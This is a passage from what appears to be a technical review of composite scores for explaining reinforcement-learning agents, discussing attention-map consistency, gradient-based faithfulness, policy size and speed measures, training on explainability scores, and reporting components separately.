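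A diffuse map can get much of the consistency score even if its ranking of the features is completely unstable. The maps (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4) rank the features in opposite orders, but their cosine similarity is 0.67. Two sharp maps that each put 0.97 on a different feature have a similarity of only 0.02.

High consistency is not always desirable, either. When the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man become edible, they change colour and little else on the screen changes, but Ms. Pac-Man now has a reason to chase ghosts she would otherwise flee. Whether a score should penalise a different map here depends on how close two states must be to count as similar, which Fatehi and colleagues do not specify.

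### Gradients as the measure of faithfulness

Faithfulness has the largest weight in the score and the most questionable definition. It compares attention with the gradient of total utility, not with the gradient of the agent's output, and utility can depend heavily on a feature that the agent ignores. In Pong, for instance, the expected return depends on where the ball is, so an agent that attends to the ball but bases its actions on the opponent's paddle could score well on this component.

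The paper does not specify whether the derivative includes the feature's effect on the agent's own actions. Including it would not fully solve the problem, because when an agent has chosen nearly the best division of resources, a small change in that division often makes little difference to utility. A feature could therefore strongly influence what the agent does but have a gradient close to zero.

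Using the gradient of the agent's output would be better, but it would still assume that gradients correctly measure importance. Gradients describe only tiny changes, and how they compare with other methods in masking tests depends on the mask. Agreement with gradients establishes that the attention map is faithful only if gradients reliably show what drives the agent, and in that case one could use them as the explanation and would not need the map.

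With few features, a high correlation can also arise by chance. For four pairs of unrelated numbers drawn from normal distributions, every correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely, so there is a 15% chance of a correlation at least as high as agent B's 0.7. Averaging over many independent states would reduce this problem.

Components called "faithfulness" can also measure different kinds of faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight established measures in a common form and found that they differ in which altered inputs they compare, what change in the output counts in the explanation's favour, and how they combine the results. For example, one measure requires the attribution scores to predict the size of each change in the output, while another requires only that removing the highest-scoring features lowers the output.

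### Scores in studies of games

Weighted scores for attention maps, like the one by Fatehi and colleagues, seem to be rare in work on games. Pham and Cangelosi say no standard benchmark for interpretability exists. Several studies reduce some aspect of an explanation to one number, and most publish the formula. Qian and colleagues report fidelity, which is a single measurement rather than a composite. The EDGE score for critical time steps is closer to a composite, because halving the length of a run of steps improves the score as much as doubling the run's effect on the reward.

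*BASIL* (2025) describes a method that evolves policies made of simple rules and scores each policy by

fitness = average return − λ · number of conditions in the rules

λ sets how many points of reward are subtracted for each condition, so a value that suits one game may be useless in another. With λ = 1, a set of rules with 25 conditions would always have a negative fitness in Pong, because the highest possible score is 21. In Breakout, where good agents score about 400, the same penalty would hardly matter.

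*Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) scores demonstrations of an agent's play. One component of the score is certainty, the average probability the policy gave to the actions it took. Low certainty raises the score because moments when the agent is uncertain can reveal its weaknesses. This makes sense for choosing which demonstrations to show people, but it would make little sense for scoring the agent itself.

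Researchers also disagree about which kind of attention is better. In *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Pandey (2025) compared five agents on CoinRun, three of which also earned a reward for curiosity. The paper introduces attention diversity, which measures how much of the screen the attention covers, and attention change rate, which measures how much it shifts over time. Pandey treats broad, changing attention as a strength, whereas the score for mobile networks is higher when attention is narrow and steady. The same agent, playing the same way, could therefore score well on one approach and badly on the other.

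Pandey gives no formula or values for the two new measures. The results table lists other measures, including the coverage of the Grad-CAM maps, which ranged from 28.1% for DQN to 37.6% for one of the curious agents. The text describes DQN's attention as narrow in one place and broad in another, and a published attention diversity value might have settled which description is right.

The clustering scores in the same table have a different problem. Pandey trained a separate network to compress the frames each agent had encountered, then measured how neatly the compressed frames formed clusters. Neither step used the agent's own network. The scores depend on where the agent went in the game, but they do not show how it represents what it sees.

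### The size and speed of a policy

In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) measure the policy rather than a map. They trained about 40,000 simple policies to copy expert neural networks. These policies were linear formulas, small neural networks and decision trees, including trees whose splits combine several features.

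In one study, researchers turned policies into Python programs that spell out every operation, a step they call unfolding. They then ran the programs on the same type of processor and recorded two substitutes for simulatability. The time per decision approximates how hard it would be for a person to work out one action, and the program's size in bytes approximates how hard it would be to read the whole policy.

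Without unfolding, policies of the same kind got almost the same values even when their parameter counts differed greatly. A small and a large neural network may both run quickly because the software performs many multiplications at once, which a person working by hand cannot do.

The two measures gave different rankings. Trees were more interpretable than neural networks when measured by time, but a neural network could be more interpretable than a tree with a similar number of parameters when measured by size. This happens because a decision follows only one path through a tree. A balanced tree with 128 endpoints contains 127 questions, but reaching an action takes only seven of them. Kohler and colleagues therefore kept the measures separate, since combining them would have required choosing how to weight bytes against microseconds.

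They also found that the kind of policy with the best trade-off between reward and interpretability depended on the game. It was a neural network in LunarLander and a tree in Pong. Some fairly simple policies solved Pong, where the agent received 20 numbers describing the objects on the screen, but none solved Seaquest, where it received 180.

The results agree with earlier user studies in which people found trees easier to understand than equations, but Kohler and colleagues did not run a user study of their own. Their measures also cannot show whether the variables mean anything to a reader, because a program that tests an unnamed feature can be as short as one that tests whether the ball is above the paddle. A short, fast program explains the original network well only if it copies the network closely.

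### Training an agent to raise its score

Fatehi and colleagues use their score as a training target. They add it to the quantity the system maximises and to the agents' reward at every step, and they add a loss for each of the three components. A high score after such training would show that the training worked, but it would be weak evidence that people can understand the agents better, because the agents may have learned to raise the score in ways that do not help people understand them.

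The paper reports an explainability of 89% for its agents, 68% for a simpler attention-based agent and 15% for an ordinary MAPPO agent, but it never connects these percentages to the formula. The MAPPO figure is especially puzzling, since the formula needs attention weights and the paper groups MAPPO with black-box methods. The paper's agents use the same attention weights to choose their actions, and the paper argues that this makes the explanations faithful. But a weight can be used in a calculation without showing how much its feature contributed to the result.

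An earlier experiment shows that training can easily raise sparsity. In 2019, Nikulin, Kosch and colleagues trained agents with attention layers on six Atari games and added λ times the entropy of the attention to the training loss. With λ = 0.0005, the attention became more concentrated and the agents learned as quickly as before. In every game except BeamRider, they found a value of λ that clearly reduced the entropy without making the agents play worse. None of the BeamRider agents played well, probably because training stopped too early.

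They conclude that the penalty can make agents more interpretable with little downside. That may be true, since the sharper maps have a few distinct peaks that a researcher can trace back through the network. However, a network can also produce a sharper map without changing what it computes. Suppose its output is Σ uᵢ αᵢ vᵢ, where vᵢ is the value at location i, αᵢ is a fixed attention weight and uᵢ is a weight in the next layer.

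| | Location 1 | Each of locations 2 to 4 | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even attention, α × u | 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 | 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 | 0 |
| Sharp attention, α × u | 0.97 × 0.258 = 0.25 | 0.01 × 25 = 0.25 | 0.88 |

Both networks give the same output for every input, but one has a sparsity of 0 and the other 0.88. Real attention changes from state to state, so later layers in a trained network could not undo it completely, but they could undo part of it. Nikulin, Kosch and colleagues did not test whether the bright locations had become more important to the agents' actions.

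Other training schemes also depend on chosen weights. Annasamy and Sycara trained their Atari agent on a weighted sum of four losses, one of which pushes the attention towards a single cluster, but pictures of these clusters were still a poor guide to the agent's actions. In *Distilling Gaming Strategy through Explainability in Tetris*, Lagiokapa, Loupas and colleagues (2025) adjust the influence of an explainability term during training according to how well the agent plays, partly to make it discover different strategies. This means the term helps shape the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

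Improving one component can help or harm another. Decker and colleagues combined several heatmaps of the same image classifier into a weighted average, choosing the weights to improve faithfulness. They then measured how much the combined map changed after small changes to the image, where lower is better. On the network VGG16, the combined map scored 0.64, worse than the 0.60 of a plain average. On ResNet18, it scored 0.47, better than the plain average's 0.53. Trade-offs found on one network may therefore not hold on another.

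### The case for a single number

People could not have judged 40,000 policies in a user study, so comparing that many required an automatic measure. A fixed formula also prevents researchers from choosing only the frames where their method looks good, and lets them track the same quantity throughout training. A company that has to choose one agent must weigh the components against one another anyway, and a published formula makes that judgement visible.

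The details of a score are easier to justify when the explanation has a definite purpose. Shanklin and colleagues examine the notices that US lenders must send to rejected loan applicants. A notice must accurately give the main reasons for the decision. These rules support some choices in a measure of faithfulness but leave others open. No comparable rules exist for a heatmap of Pong, so its designer has to say what it is for.

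Researchers can also check whether their conclusions depend on the weights. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) introduces an index of how stable explanations are for business software, which gives more weight to the features that rank highest in an explanation. The ranking of the models stayed the same under all five weighting schemes the researchers compared. It did depend partly on how they defined stability, because a different stability measure ranked the same model first but put some of the others in a different order.

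Two agents can sometimes be ranked without choosing weights. If one is at least as good as the other on every component and better on at least one, its total cannot be lower under any positive weights. Neither agent A nor agent B meets this condition, so their order depends on the weights.

### Reporting the components separately

Researchers can also report each component separately and leave out the total, as *XRL-Bench* does with four measures of fidelity and one of stability. This can reveal large disagreements between measures. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) compared 17 attribution methods, and occlusion ranked 2nd on one measure of faithfulness and 16th on another. Its average rank over all eleven faithfulness measures is about 9, which makes it look mediocre and hides how much its results varied.

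Beylier and colleagues measured the attention on each object separately and compared the resulting profiles across four learning algorithms. They used a statistic that is 0 if the groups overlap completely and 1 if they are fully separate. It ranged from 0.80 in Pong to 0.93 in Ms. Pac-Man. The profiles therefore distinguish agents that might look equal on a single sparsity value. They add that a profile cannot show on its own whether the agent uses an object, so they combine it with tests of behaviour.

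In *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, Afifi (2026) uses a scorecard for neural networks that plan delivery routes to 50 customers, choosing one stop at a time. It has five criteria:

| Criterion | How Afifi measures it |
|---|---|
| Fidelity | How often the network's choice changes after a change to the customers with the highest attribution |
| Concentration | The share of attribution on the top features, and one minus normalised entropy |
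| Stability | How often maps agree between networks trained from different random starting points |
| Sanity | The fidelity of the trained network divided by that of a network with random weights |
| Actionability | How often a small change to the delivery problem leads to a different choice |

Afifi compared three attribution methods: plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares each input with a reference value. They were almost equally faithful. Changing the most important customer altered the network's choice about half the time, and the methods' averages differed by no more than 0.02. But they attributed the choices to different inputs. For the network with the simplest encoder, plain gradients put about 60% of the attribution on vehicle capacity and customer demand. Integrated gradients put the largest share, over 40%, on delivery time windows. DeepLIFT tended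 to put the largest share on the current state of the route.

Afifi takes this as an argument for using several criteria. But the fidelity test could not have shown which reason was right, because it changes whole customers, and the methods disagree about which customer properties matter. Three methods can identify the same customer as important but disagree about whether the reason is its demand or its time window. Testing the reasons would require changing only the time windows or only the demands and recording how often the network's choice changes.

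In the sanity column, the trained network with the simplest encoder changed its choice 1.7 times as often as its random version, while the ratio for one of the more complex encoders was 4.2. Afifi concludes that part of the simple network's map reflects its architecture rather than what it learned. However, the random version changed its choice in 27% of cases, although the log probability of the original choice fell by only 0.01 on average. This suggests that the random version had almost no preference between customers, so even a tiny disturbance could change its choice. The low ratio may therefore reflect the random network more than the trained network's map.

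The network with the best results on five of the eight measures in Afifi's main chart had one of the least stable explanations. When Afifi trained it from different random starting points, its explanation maps agreed on the most important type of constraint only 63% of the time, compared with 95% to 99% for networks with the simplest encoder. A composite score would have to mark the network down for this disagreement. But networks trained from different starting points may make their decisions for different reasons, in which case faithful maps should disagree.
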